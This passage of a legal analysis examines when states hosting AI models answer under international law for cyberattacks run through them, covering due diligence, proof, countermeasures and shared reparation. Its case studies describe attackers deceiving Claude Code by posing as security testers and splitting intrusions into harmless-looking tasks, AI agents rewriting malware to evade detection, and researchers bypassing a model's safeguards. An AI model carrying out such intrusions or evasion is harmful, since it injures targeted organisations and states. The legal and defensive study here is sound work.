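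The result could be different if the defence ministry had asked an engineer on Day 32 to remove the protection for power grids, knowing that the ally planned a blackout the next day. The ministry would then have taken an essential step in a specific operation, in coordination with the ally. Under either test, the supplying state would probably have become a party to the war, because the ministry's act would have been official and directly connected to the harm. The rules on targeting would also bind the ministry directly, so it could no longer treat the legality of the blackout as only its ally's problem.

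The engineer would probably have been directly participating in hostilities while changing the setting. Whether the other three engineers also lost protection depends on their own work and, under the broader view, on whether they were available to make similar changes.

If the state had become a party, the company's servers could have been a military objective while they ran the ally's attacks. The Charter would still forbid the enemy to strike them, because the enemy is the aggressor. But a soldier who carried out the strike would not commit a war crime merely by doing so, provided that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive and the attackers took precautions. After access ended on Day 45, the state would stop being a party once the change was clearly lasting, and the servers would stop being a military objective unless the ally regained access or the servers had another military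 use.

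## What the host state must do to prevent harm

A state that stays out of a war can still break international law if it lets others attack from servers on its territory. Breach of this duty of due diligence is the simplest claim to bring against a state whose companies host AI models that can be used in cyberattacks, because it concerns the state's own inaction. However, several governments, including that of the United States, deny that the duty is binding law in cyberspace.

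### Where the duty comes from

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

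In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice found that Albania could have warned the approaching ships even if the mines had been laid only the night before. A government that learns of a cyberattack too late to stop it may likewise have to warn the target.

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of potential harm to another state's rights, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce that harm.

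The Tallinn Manual adapts the duty to cyber operations. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its government's control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts did not think the rules included a general duty to prevent operations that have not yet begun.

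The 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment describes a stronger duty. Under the Genocide Convention, a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the likely perpetrators. It cannot argue in its defense that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The Court confined this reasoning to genocide, so the victim of a cyberattack cannot rely on it directly. But Japan's 2021 statement on cyber operations also uses the territorial state's capacity to influence the attackers as a factor.

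In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court held that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, that the standard of due diligence is stringent, and that a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The state is then responsible for its failure to regulate, but the emissions are not attributed to it. This reasoning would suit a state that hosts AI developers, because it requires the state to regulate before any particular harm occurs. However, the opinion concerns the environment, and governments disagree about whether environmental duties carry over to cyberspace.

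The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. Her first report, published in 2026, mainly surveys the field, so governments cannot yet rely on the Commission for an answer.

### What the victim has to show

The duty applies only if the operation used the host state's territory. According to Norway's 2021 statement, the operator can use infrastructure there remotely. The Netherlands takes the same view and says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack without first establishing who was behind it. The duty therefore covers an ally's cyber command that sends instructions from abroad to a model hosted in the state.

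The operation must also violate a right of another state. If the ally lawfully disables the invader's air defences, it violates no right, so this duty does not require the host state to stop it. The condition is harder to apply to espionage and to intrusions that do no damage, because governments disagree about whether these breach sovereignty.

Most governments also require that the harm be serious. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Czech Republic does not require physical damage and gives serious effects on hospitals and other medical facilities as an example. No government has published a threshold in money or number of people affected.

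Most disputes will be about whether the host state knew of the operation. The International Court of Justice said in Corfu Channel that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew. Many governments accept that a state is also responsible if it should have known, a standard called constructive knowledge. Norway thinks this is easier to show when the attackers used well-known malware than when they used something sophisticated and new. New Zealand said in 2020 that if a binding duty did exist, it should require actual knowledge. Ireland accepts constructive knowledge but acknowledges that states have no shared understanding of the standard.

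The standard may become stricter as governments learn more about AI. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow members of the International Law Commission that the more technological capability a state has, the more it should know. By that reasoning, a government that tests frontier models before release and receives developers' misuse reports should know more than one that does neither. This gives governments a perverse incentive not to seek such information. Constructive knowledge, which holds a state to what it should have known, only partly removes that incentive, because no state has to monitor every network on its territory.

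Finally, the state must have failed to take measures that were reasonably available. Austria uses the standard of an average "good government" and says that a state must at least inform the victim. The United States has to do more than a small country with no cyber agency because it has more resources. A state that takes all reasonable measures is not responsible if the attack succeeds anyway. But a weak response is not enough when the state could have done better, as *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) notes, citing the Tallinn Manual's commentary. The paper also criticises states for treating due diligence as an alternative to the ILC Articles. The Articles' ordinary rules apply, because the relevant conduct is the inaction of the ministry or agency that should have acted.

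### Governments that accept the duty and governments that do not

UN members have endorsed the principle since 2015, but as one of 11 norms of responsible behaviour, which they call voluntary. The UN OEWG (2025), the working group through which all members discussed cyber security, kept that description in its final report. A separate group of government experts explained in 2021 that a state has the knowledge that the principle requires when it is aware of a wrongful act or another state has notified it in good faith.

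Individual governments go further in their own statements. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* collects many of these statements, and the table gives the positions most relevant to a state hosting AI models.

| Government and year | Status of the duty | Point that matters for a host of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| African Union, 2024 | Binding | A state must not permit another state to use its infrastructure for wrongful acts |
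| Austria, 2024 | Binding | What diligence requires may change with new technology |
| Ireland, 2023 | Binding | It includes prevention when the state knows of an identifiable risk |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Binding | A separate duty covers significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activity |
| Germany, 2021 | Binding | It covers use of the territory by states as well as private groups |
| Japan, 2021 | Binding | The state must use its influence over groups that it supports |
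| Netherlands, 2019 | Binding | The attacker's location is irrelevant |
| Canada, 2022 | Undecided | It expects a state with knowledge to take reasonable steps |
| United States, 2021 | Not established as a general obligation | A state that receives notice of harmful activity must still take reasonable steps |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Not established for cyberspace | Appropriate steps are important, but as a matter of voluntary behaviour |
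| Israel, 2020 | Not binding in cyberspace | Environmental rules do not fit networks in private hands |

France, Italy, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Estonia, the Czech Republic and Denmark also treat the duty as binding. Poland said only that states "should" exercise due care, and Singapore asked for clarification of the threshold and the measures required. China's 2021 statement is mandatory in tone and unusually broad, since it covers activities that undermine another state's national security or interests, whether or not they violate a right.

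Chatham House found in a 2026 study of Russia's cyber proxies that most states with published positions consider the duty of due diligence binding, but that some, including New Zealand, do not. New Zealand updated its position in 2025 and, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, expanded its discussion of due diligence.

Supporters argue that the duty follows from sovereignty, because a state that claims exclusive control over its territory has to answer for what it knowingly allows there. Estonia adds that without the duty, victims would be defenceless whenever they could not prove which state was behind an attack.

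Opponents of a general obligation do not dispute the Corfu Channel judgment, but they argue that what governments do online does not yet amount to customary law. Britain points out that states call the UN norm non-binding. The United States has found neither the state practice nor the belief in a legal duty that would support a general obligation. It says that a state "must take reasonable steps" once it receives notice, but did not explain whether that is a legal duty.

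Israel's reasoning is the most detailed. It contrasts cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised, with a polluting power plant, which the state typically controls or at least oversees. That description of cyberspace fits hackers who briefly rent a server, but a hosted frontier model is much more like the power plant. A few companies run such models from a known number of data centres, keep customer accounts and logs, and can shut the models down. Even a government that shares Israel's doubts about cyberspace in general therefore has less reason to reject the duty here.

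A lawyer advising an American agency should still report that the United States does not accept the general duty. This hardly changes the practical advice, because the United States says it must act once notified, and other governments will judge it by the rule they accept.

### Two espionage campaigns that used Claude

Two real cases involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, provide a test of the duty. Neither attacker was a US ally, and Anthropic did not agree to help either of them.

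Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

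Before Anthropic noticed the operation, the United States had no evident reason to know about it, and no government accepts a duty to watch every account. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with authorities. It did not name the authorities, but if American agencies were among them, the United States had actual knowledge from then on. A diligent government would have wanted the accounts banned, and the company had already done that. That left the government to warn foreign states whose agencies were among the targets and to look for other American infrastructure that the group was using. Nothing public suggests that it failed to do so.

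After the November 2025 publication, Washington could no longer call it a remote possibility that a foreign intelligence service would run intrusions through an American model. But knowing of this type of threat is different from knowing of a specific operation. Even Ireland's preventive duty requires an identifiable risk from actors within the state's jurisdiction, and a foreign officer working from abroad may not be such an actor. The stronger argument is that a good government, having seen one such case, would have required developers to report the next one promptly.

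The later case is closer to the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It also says its findings agree with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

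The group wanted drone technology in particular. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering that system. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests connected with Ukraine. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt the code until the product no longer detected it.

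In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on the hotel method. An American official who read it would have learned of the campaign, but not necessarily that the group was using an American company's model for part of it. A claimant could argue that the government should have asked the leading developers whether the group was using their services. That is reasonable to expect of a state with America's resources, though few governments have clearly included such a duty in their statements on constructive knowledge.

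Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but does not say when it told them. Whether the government met its duty depends mostly on that date. If it learned of the operation only after the company had closed the accounts, its remaining duty was to pass on warnings, above all to Ukraine. If it learned while the group was still at work and agreed to leave the accounts open to watch them, it would have to justify the delay. Gathering evidence might justify a delay of a few days, provided that the government warned the people whose mailboxes were being copied.

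Ukraine would face other difficulties. Under the narrower view of sovereignty, stealing files may not violate any of Ukraine's rights, though Ukraine could argue that the thefts served an unlawful invasion and interfered with its government. Ukraine would also have to prove serious harm, which is easier for stolen drone designs than for a scanned mail server. Finally, Claude may have processed some requests on servers outside the United States, and the Corfu Channel wording refers only to territory. Several governments extend the duty to persons within a state's jurisdiction, which would cover an American company wherever its servers were.

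On the public facts, the United States probably did not breach the duty in either case. The developer acted first, and the government has not shown what it would have done if the developer had refused.

### What the June 2026 order shows about capacity

Three months before Anthropic published its account of the Russian case, the American government showed how far it could restrict access to AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it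 cut off everyone's access.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June it lifted all controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Less capable models, including a Chinese one, had found the same software flaws.

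For due diligence, the order is strong evidence that the United States has the capacity to act. A government that can cut off every foreign user of a model within hours cannot easily claim that it could not stop one ally's account. It can also make less formal requests. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such requests may fail, as when Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

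The order is poor evidence that the United States accepts a legal duty. The government justified it on grounds of American national security and export law, and did not mention other states' rights. The order also did not cover the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that GTG-20006 used in the Russian case.

The government might answer a future claim by arguing that domestic law gave it no power to act. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the doubts about the department's authority. The department had never before treated access to a hosted model as an export, and three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took the opposite view of cloud software. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. A customer with employees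 in Canada sued to overturn the department's order.

Those doubts matter in an American court, but they would not excuse the United States internationally, because a state cannot rely on its own law to justify breaking an international obligation. Costa Rica also lists adequate legislation among the signs of diligence. A host state that lacks a clear power to suspend a dangerous account should create one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department uses such letters privately, which leaves other companies unsure about the threat. A published power to suspend particular accounts would be quicker to use against an ally and much less disruptive than cutting off every foreigner.

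After the dispute, Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely with the government, including by quickly reporting significant misuse and sharing its threat reports in advance. This will help the United States prevent harm, but it will also make it harder for the government to claim that it did not know about misuse, because it will receive warnings that once stayed inside the company.

### Why the developer answers only to its state

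The duty of due diligence under international law binds states, so Anthropic owed Ukraine no such duty. A company that ignores obvious misuse commits an internationally wrongful act only if its conduct is attributable to a state. Its government may be responsible for failing to regulate or stop the company, which is then subject to any measures that government imposes through licences, contracts, fines or prosecution.

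International criminal law applies to individuals, so people inside the company are in a different position from the company itself. The Chatham House study notes that executives of Russian hosting companies could be responsible for war crimes if they provided essential services for the attacks and met the other elements of the crime. Assisting a crime requires the purpose of facilitating it. An executive who set up a service to help an ally attack hospitals could meet that requirement, while a developer that misses an attacker or reacts too slowly clearly does not.

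Companies are the ones that see the misuse, so the state's duty is of little use unless the state makes them act. In the abstract of *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled harm below the level of force, Julian Luo proposes that states meet their obligation, where it applies, by regulating the companies that supply computing power and cloud services. States could require these companies to identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. Luo does not claim that providers themselves owe the duty. The burden would rise with the severity and likelihood of harm, the provider's knowledge and control, the means available to it and its leverage over the customer.

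The proposal suits hosted models because providers already do much of this. For example, Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks on the safeguards. The measures would also produce the evidence a victim needs. But customer checks would not have caught a spy who claimed to be a security tester or a thief using someone else's account. In another case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Reporting and suspension would therefore do more good than customer checks.

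Records of this kind also expose innocent customers, and both Austria and the Czech Republic insist that due diligence measures respect human rights. Luo's limit to defined high-risk activity is the right solution, but that activity would still have to be defined, and it would be hard to write a definition that covers attacks split into harmless-looking tasks.

Even a well-written scheme would not cover an ally's military account if the government exempted that account for secrecy. The government would then have to monitor the account itself. If it learned through this monitoring that the ally was about to commit a wrongful act and kept the service running, it could also be responsible for knowingly assisting that act.

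### Open weights and the end of capacity

The host state can act to prevent harm from a hosted model for as long as the service runs, but it loses most of that ability when a developer publishes a model's weights. Removing the files from a website does not affect the copies that users already have.

The host state's territory is also no longer in use if an ally downloads a model from a server there and attacks from its own soil a year later. The victim would have to argue that the release itself was the harmful act. The second duty Costa Rica recognizes, to prevent significant cross-border harm even from lawful activity, offers some basis for this argument, as does the climate opinion by analogy. But the victim would need to show that the state knew of the danger when it allowed the release and could have taken reasonable measures then, such as testing the model first or requiring the developer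 to remove its most dangerous abilities. No government's published position clearly requires such measures.

After release, the host state can still share what it knows about the model's behaviour, help victims repair their systems, and prosecute attackers who operate from its territory. The host state also loses control when an ally hosts its own copy, as Ukraine has begun to do.

### Common mistakes

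The host state must make a reasonable effort to prevent attacks from its territory. A state that acts promptly and fails has not breached this duty, though governments sometimes treat it as a promise that no attack will leave their territory.

Even after the company bans the attackers' account, the government may have to warn the target, particularly if the attackers have stolen passwords that will keep working.

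Most governments that accept the duty apply it to operations by other states as well as by private groups, so an ally's operations probably do not fall outside it just because the ally is a sovereign state. The host state also usually has more influence over an ally than over a criminal gang.

### The invented example on Day 40

The uninvolved state lost 4,000 modems and 12 million euros to the ally's malware. Its main claim is against the ally. Whether it also has a claim against the host state depends first on where the malware came from. If the ally's programmers wrote the malware and released it from their own machines, nobody used the host state's territory, and the claim against the host state fails.

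Suppose instead that the hosted model wrote the malware and released it from the company's servers. The operation then used the host state's territory and probably violated the uninvolved state's sovereignty. The harm probably qualifies as serious because losses of 3,000 euros per modem go well beyond inconvenience, though the claim would be stronger if some of the modems had served clinics or a power company. Britain, as the host state, would contest both the duty to prevent harm and the rule of sovereignty.

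The host state's knowledge is harder to prove. The Day 20 report did not mention self-spreading malware or the uninvolved state. The uninvolved state could reply that a good government would have asked the company what other operations the ally was running without supervision, and that the host state had 20 days to ask. If the company could have answered from its logs, this argument is reasonable under the "should have known" standard, but it fails if the law requires actual knowledge.

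The result changes with what the government learned and when:

| What the government knew | What it had to do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Day 20 report | At most, ask the company about other risky operations | Probably no breach, though constructive knowledge is arguable |
| On Day 38 the company warned that the model had written malware with no geographical limit | Have the company block its release and press the ally to stop | Breach if it did nothing for two days |
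| On Day 41 the uninvolved state complained, and the malware was still taking commands through the company's servers | Cut off the commands, preserve the logs and share technical details | Breach if it waited until access ended on Day 45 |
| On Day 41 the uninvolved state complained, but the malware was spreading without any connection to the servers | Help the victim identify and remove the malware | Breach only if it withheld help that it could reasonably have given |

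The Day 38 row is closest to Corfu Channel. Two days may not be enough time to persuade an ally to redesign its operation, but it is enough to telephone the company and warn neighbouring states. The government could not argue that it lacked the means to act, because it had licensed the service and could suspend it.

If the company had transferred the weights on Day 1, the ally would have produced and released the malware on its own machines. The host state could not have stopped it on Day 38 or Day 41, and the malware would not have come from the host state's territory. The host state could still pass on what the company knew about the model, and a careful government would do so. On most published positions, however, the uninvolved state would have a due diligence claim only against the ally.

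## Proving a claim and responding to a supplying state

An injured state usually starts with little evidence beyond damaged machines and some malware. This evidence may identify the attacking state, but it seldom shows who supplied the tools. A claim against a supplying state therefore needs separate evidence of what that state provided and what its officials knew.

### From technical tracing to a legal finding

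Investigators look for the servers the attackers used, the code they left behind, and methods or timing that match earlier operations. AI weakens some of these clues because a model can write new code for every target, and two unrelated customers of the same model may leave similar code. Investigators also use AI to sort their data, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may be hard to explain or verify how such a tool reached its result.

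The government then makes a political choice about whether to blame another state publicly, and it may rely on intelligence that it would never show a judge. Public blame cannot by itself justify a response that would otherwise be unlawful. Even sanctions on named hackers need not imply a legal finding against a state, as Germany has said of the EU's cyber sanctions.

A legal finding of state responsibility requires proof that the people behind the operation had a relationship with the state that the attribution rules recognise, and that the operation breached an obligation of that state. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, an invented case, ransomware disrupts hospitals and trains. A security company reports that the attackers were very likely a group that experts identify with another state's military cyber unit, and several intelligence services agree. That is enough to treat the attack as the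 other state's act, because soldiers are state organs. The same evidence would not reveal a supplier. To make a claim against a supplying state, the claimant would need proof that its officials approved, paid for or directed the supply. A claim of assistance would also need proof of what those officials knew.

### Standards of proof

The ILC Articles do not cover evidence. In international courts, a state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. Some writers would reverse this burden in cyber disputes, so that the state whose infrastructure the attackers used would have to prove that it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues found no basis for this in current law. They describe four standards of proof, from lowest to highest:

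- prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it;
- a preponderance of the evidence, which is more persuasive than the opposing evidence;
- clear and convincing evidence, which makes the claim highly probable;
- proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require.

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof. In the Bosnian Genocide case it required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was so grave. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American frigate in 1988. Its evidence included other mines from the same area with serial numbers that matched Iranian stock. The Court called this highly suggestive but not conclusive. Malware that shares code with an ally's known tools is similar evidence, so a court would probably require more.

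Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a claimant may rely more freely on inference when another state has exclusive control of the proof, but the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. The claimant also cannot count on the Court to obtain secret files. In the Genocide case, Bosnia asked for unredacted minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, and the Court declined to order Serbia to produce them.

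The injured state may want to break into the company's servers to find proof. In Corfu Channel, Britain had swept the minefield without Albania's consent, and the Court condemned the sweep but relied on the evidence it produced. The Chinese and European members of Chen's group disagree about using such evidence outside court. The Chinese members think a state should not base public blame or countermeasures on it. The European members think the state is responsible for the intrusion but may still rely on an accurate finding. The European view is closer to what the Court did.

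The prevailing view is that a state responding without going to court needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. Estonia asks for reasonable certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of tracing attacks does not justify a lower standard of proof. According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act, even if its mistake was reasonable.

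### Records that show the supplier's part

| Record | What it could prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account ran the attack and what the model did | The company or its cloud provider; after a weights transfer, only the ally |
| Contract and licence file | What the ally bought and how far the government was involved | The company, the ally and the licensing ministry |
| Incident reports | When the company and its government learned of misuse | The company and the agency that received them |
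| Engineers' change records | Who asked for a safeguard to be removed | The company and the ally's cyber command |
| Messages between the governments | Whether officials knew of a planned attack | Both governments, and possibly a foreign intelligence service |
| Malware samples and network records | What the attack did and when each machine failed | The injured state |

The injured state controls only the last of these, and the others may be lost. If a provider deletes logs after 30 days, the period Anthropic set for Fable 5, the logs of a Day 18 attack will be deleted by Day 48. The first letter to the host state should therefore ask it to preserve the records. Investigators can also request them under a treaty on criminal cooperation, though such treaties usually let a state refuse on security grounds. Developers' public misuse reports may help, but they often omit dates and customers'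 names.

A due diligence claim is easier to prove because the injured state can create part of the evidence itself. It can send the host state a diplomatic note listing the servers involved and the harm under way, which establishes that the host state knew by that date at the latest. The main dispute is then over what the host state did.

### Whether the injured state must publish its evidence

According to CCDCOE, eleven governments, including those of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Israel, deny that a state must publish the evidence behind an accusation. Chen and colleagues found no published national position that accepts such a duty. Russia says states should not publicly blame another state without technical evidence. UN experts agreed in 2015 that accusations should be substantiated, but their recommendation is not binding.

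Without a duty to disclose evidence, a victim can protect its sources, but a supplying state can also deny an accusation without opening its files. A victim that wants other governments to join its sanctions will usually have to show them some evidence. Germany, which denies that such a duty exists, still advises states to give information and reasons where they can.

### Protest, sanctions and countermeasures

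Protests, public accusations and expulsions of diplomats are normally acts of retorsion, which are unfriendly but lawful and so need no legal justification. Travel bans and asset freezes usually qualify too, unless they violate a treaty, a human right or an official's immunity. Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu, in *Countermeasures of Others* (2024), consider many sanctions likely to be lawful in themselves, so states can join them without relying on the law of countermeasures. The injured state could also stop its ministries from buying the AI company's services, if no trade agreement forbids it.

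Countermeasures go further, because the injured state breaches an obligation that it owes the wrongdoer. It might suspend the wrongdoer's landing rights or disable a server on the wrongdoer's territory. The purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop or make reparation, not to punish it. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In a statement that CCDCOE reproduces, Austria accepts that the duty to notify may not apply when a cyber countermeasure is urgent.

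Countermeasures may not involve force or breach fundamental human rights. Ireland notes that they need not resemble the original wrong, so a state without hackers can respond with trade measures. Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia acted disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned their joint dam project. The injured state must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

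The most important limit on a victim state's response to a supplier is that it may direct countermeasures only at a responsible state. The victim may disable servers in the host state only if that state has committed a wrong separate from the ally's attack, such as unlawful assistance or a failure to act on a warning, and the response must be proportionate to that wrong. Shutting down a whole data centre because a government answered a warning two days late would almost certainly be excessive.

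### Necessity and self-defence

Because a plea of necessity does not require a wrongdoer, a victim state could use it before it knows who is attacking, or to justify acting against servers in a country that has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, a state may breach an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea.

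Courts apply these conditions strictly. In the Danube case, the Court rejected Hungary's plea because the environmental dangers it feared were not certain or imminent enough, and it had other ways to deal with them. If a telephone call to the host government would close the ally's account, disabling the server is not the only way to avert the danger. A state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation for the damage it causes, and necessity never excuses a use of force that the UN Charter prohibits.

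The victim may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack, and under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, supplying an ally is not an armed attack.

### Help from other states

An injured state without a cyber force may ask friendly governments to act for it. In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue distinguishes two situations that governments often confuse. A state takes third-party countermeasures in response to the breach of an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, or to a group of states that includes it. It takes collective countermeasures because the victim asked, whatever rule the wrongdoer broke. Delerue counted 33 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by June 2025, only 11 of which had addressed either kind of countermeasure.

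| Position | Third-party countermeasures | Collective countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Poland, Ireland, Costa Rica, Austria, Colombia | Estonia, Ireland, Costa Rica |
| Open to the idea | Denmark | New Zealand |
| Not permitted | None of the 11 expressly | France, Canada |
| Unclear | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, Denmark |

The table makes Ireland's position look clearer than it is, because Ireland's statement does not separate the two ideas. Outside the debate on cyberspace, Russia, China, Iran and Brazil have objected to countermeasures by states that are not directly injured, according to Talita Dias's 2024 paper for Chatham House.

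Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that weak states need help and that governments may already act together in self-defence. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), in *Police Your Own*, add that if other states can step in only after an armed attack, victims have a reason to exaggerate how serious an operation was. They propose allowing collective countermeasures when a state does not police its own networks. Under this proposal, which is not current law, a host state that ignored an ally's misuse of a model could face countermeasures.

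Opponents of countermeasures by uninjured states fear escalation and abuse by powerful states. They can also cite the Nicaragua judgment, which held that Nicaragua's alleged wrongs against its neighbours could justify countermeasures by those neighbours but not by the United States. Delerue doubts that the judgment settles the matter, because the American measures involved force and the Court found that the neighbours had not asked for them. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that only the injured state may take countermeasures.

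More recent practice is ambiguous. Many governments have frozen Russian assets since 2022, and the EU's diplomatic service has described the EU's sanctions as lawful third-party countermeasures. But governments seldom use that term for their sanctions, and some believe that freezing assets breaches no rule in the first place. *Third-Party Countermeasures*, a 2025 article, concludes that the discussion about confiscating Russian state assets illustrates how little progress states have made towards a customary rule. That seems right, although support for such a rule is growing, particularly in Europe.

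Helping the victim take its own countermeasures is less controversial. A friendly state can supply money, training or the location of a hostile server if doing so breaches none of its own obligations. Chatham House reasons that a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so Article 16 does not apply to assistance with one. But a friendly state that knows the victim's response will be disproportionate risks responsibility for assisting it. A state that lends a victim a model capable of offensive operations for a countermeasure therefore takes on the same legal risks as the original supplier.

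### Why a court claim against a supplier is hard

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept its jurisdiction in general, many with exceptions, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued. States can also consent by joining a treaty that lets the court decide disputes about its terms. Bosnia relied on such a clause in the Genocide Convention, but the Geneva Conventions do not have one.

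Even if the supplier has consented, the ally's absence may block the case under the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 judgment. German forces had taken gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome in 1943, and France, Britain and the United States later held it. Italy claimed the gold from them because Albania had seized Italian interests in the bank. The Court refused to rule on Italy's claim because it would have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented.

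The principle could block most claims of assistance, but it has limits. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared the island's administration, because it could judge Australia's conduct without first judging theirs. A claim that the supplier's own officers ran the operation might therefore survive where a claim of assistance fails. A due diligence claim falls between the two, since it concerns the host state's own inaction but still depends on harm to the claimant's rights. The pending decision in Nicaragua's case against Germany may clarify these limits.

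The General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the supplier's consent, but the opinion would not be binding and would not award compensation. If all three states agree to arbitration, consent is no longer a problem.

### How states share responsibility

Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victim can hold each of them responsible for the whole. The victim cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may be able to seek a contribution from the others. *Shared Responsibility for Cyber Operations* (Boutin, 2019) gives the example of Stuxnet. According to press reports, American and Israeli agencies developed and launched it together, which would make each state responsible for all the damage.

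An assisting state is responsible only for its own contribution, but the commentary to Article 16 does not explain how to calculate it. According to the commentary to Article 31, international tribunals have not generally reduced reparation because the harm had other causes too. Boutin concludes that a state whose help was critical could arguably owe full reparation. The *Guiding Principles* (2019), a scholarly proposal on shared responsibility, would require full reparation from every state that contributed to an indivisible injury, even if the states committed separate wrongs. A supplying state would cite the narrower commentary to Article 16, which carries more weight than the *Guiding Principles*.

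Boutin thinks a merely negligent host state would seldom owe full reparation. She makes an exception for a state that knew all about an operation and did nothing.

Courts can also estimate compensation. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, using overall sums for types of damage that the evidence did not allow it to calculate precisely.

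### Common mistakes

The victim's permitted response to each state depends on that state's own wrong, so the victim should send separate demands to the ally and to each state that helped it. Governments sometimes treat a response to the ally as a response to all of them.

The right to take countermeasures can continue after the attack ends, while the wrongdoer refuses to make reparation, subject to the rule on pending court cases. Some disagree and think the right ends with the attack.

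### The invented example and the 12 million euros

How much of its Day 40 loss the uninvolved state can ask of each state depends on what it can prove.

| Theory | Facts to prove | Claim against the ally | Claim against the supplying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally acted alone | Its cyber command released the malware | 12 million | Nothing |
| Joint operation | Officers of both states released it together | Up to 12 million | Up to 12 million, with 12 million the most it can recover in total |
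| The supplying state ran the operation | Its own personnel released it | Nothing, unless the ally helped | 12 million |
| Assistance | The model wrote the malware, and officials were practically certain it would cross the border | 12 million | A share, or arguably all if the help was essential |
| Due diligence from Day 38 | The malware came from the company's servers, and the government ignored the company's warning | 12 million | Arguably up to 12 million |
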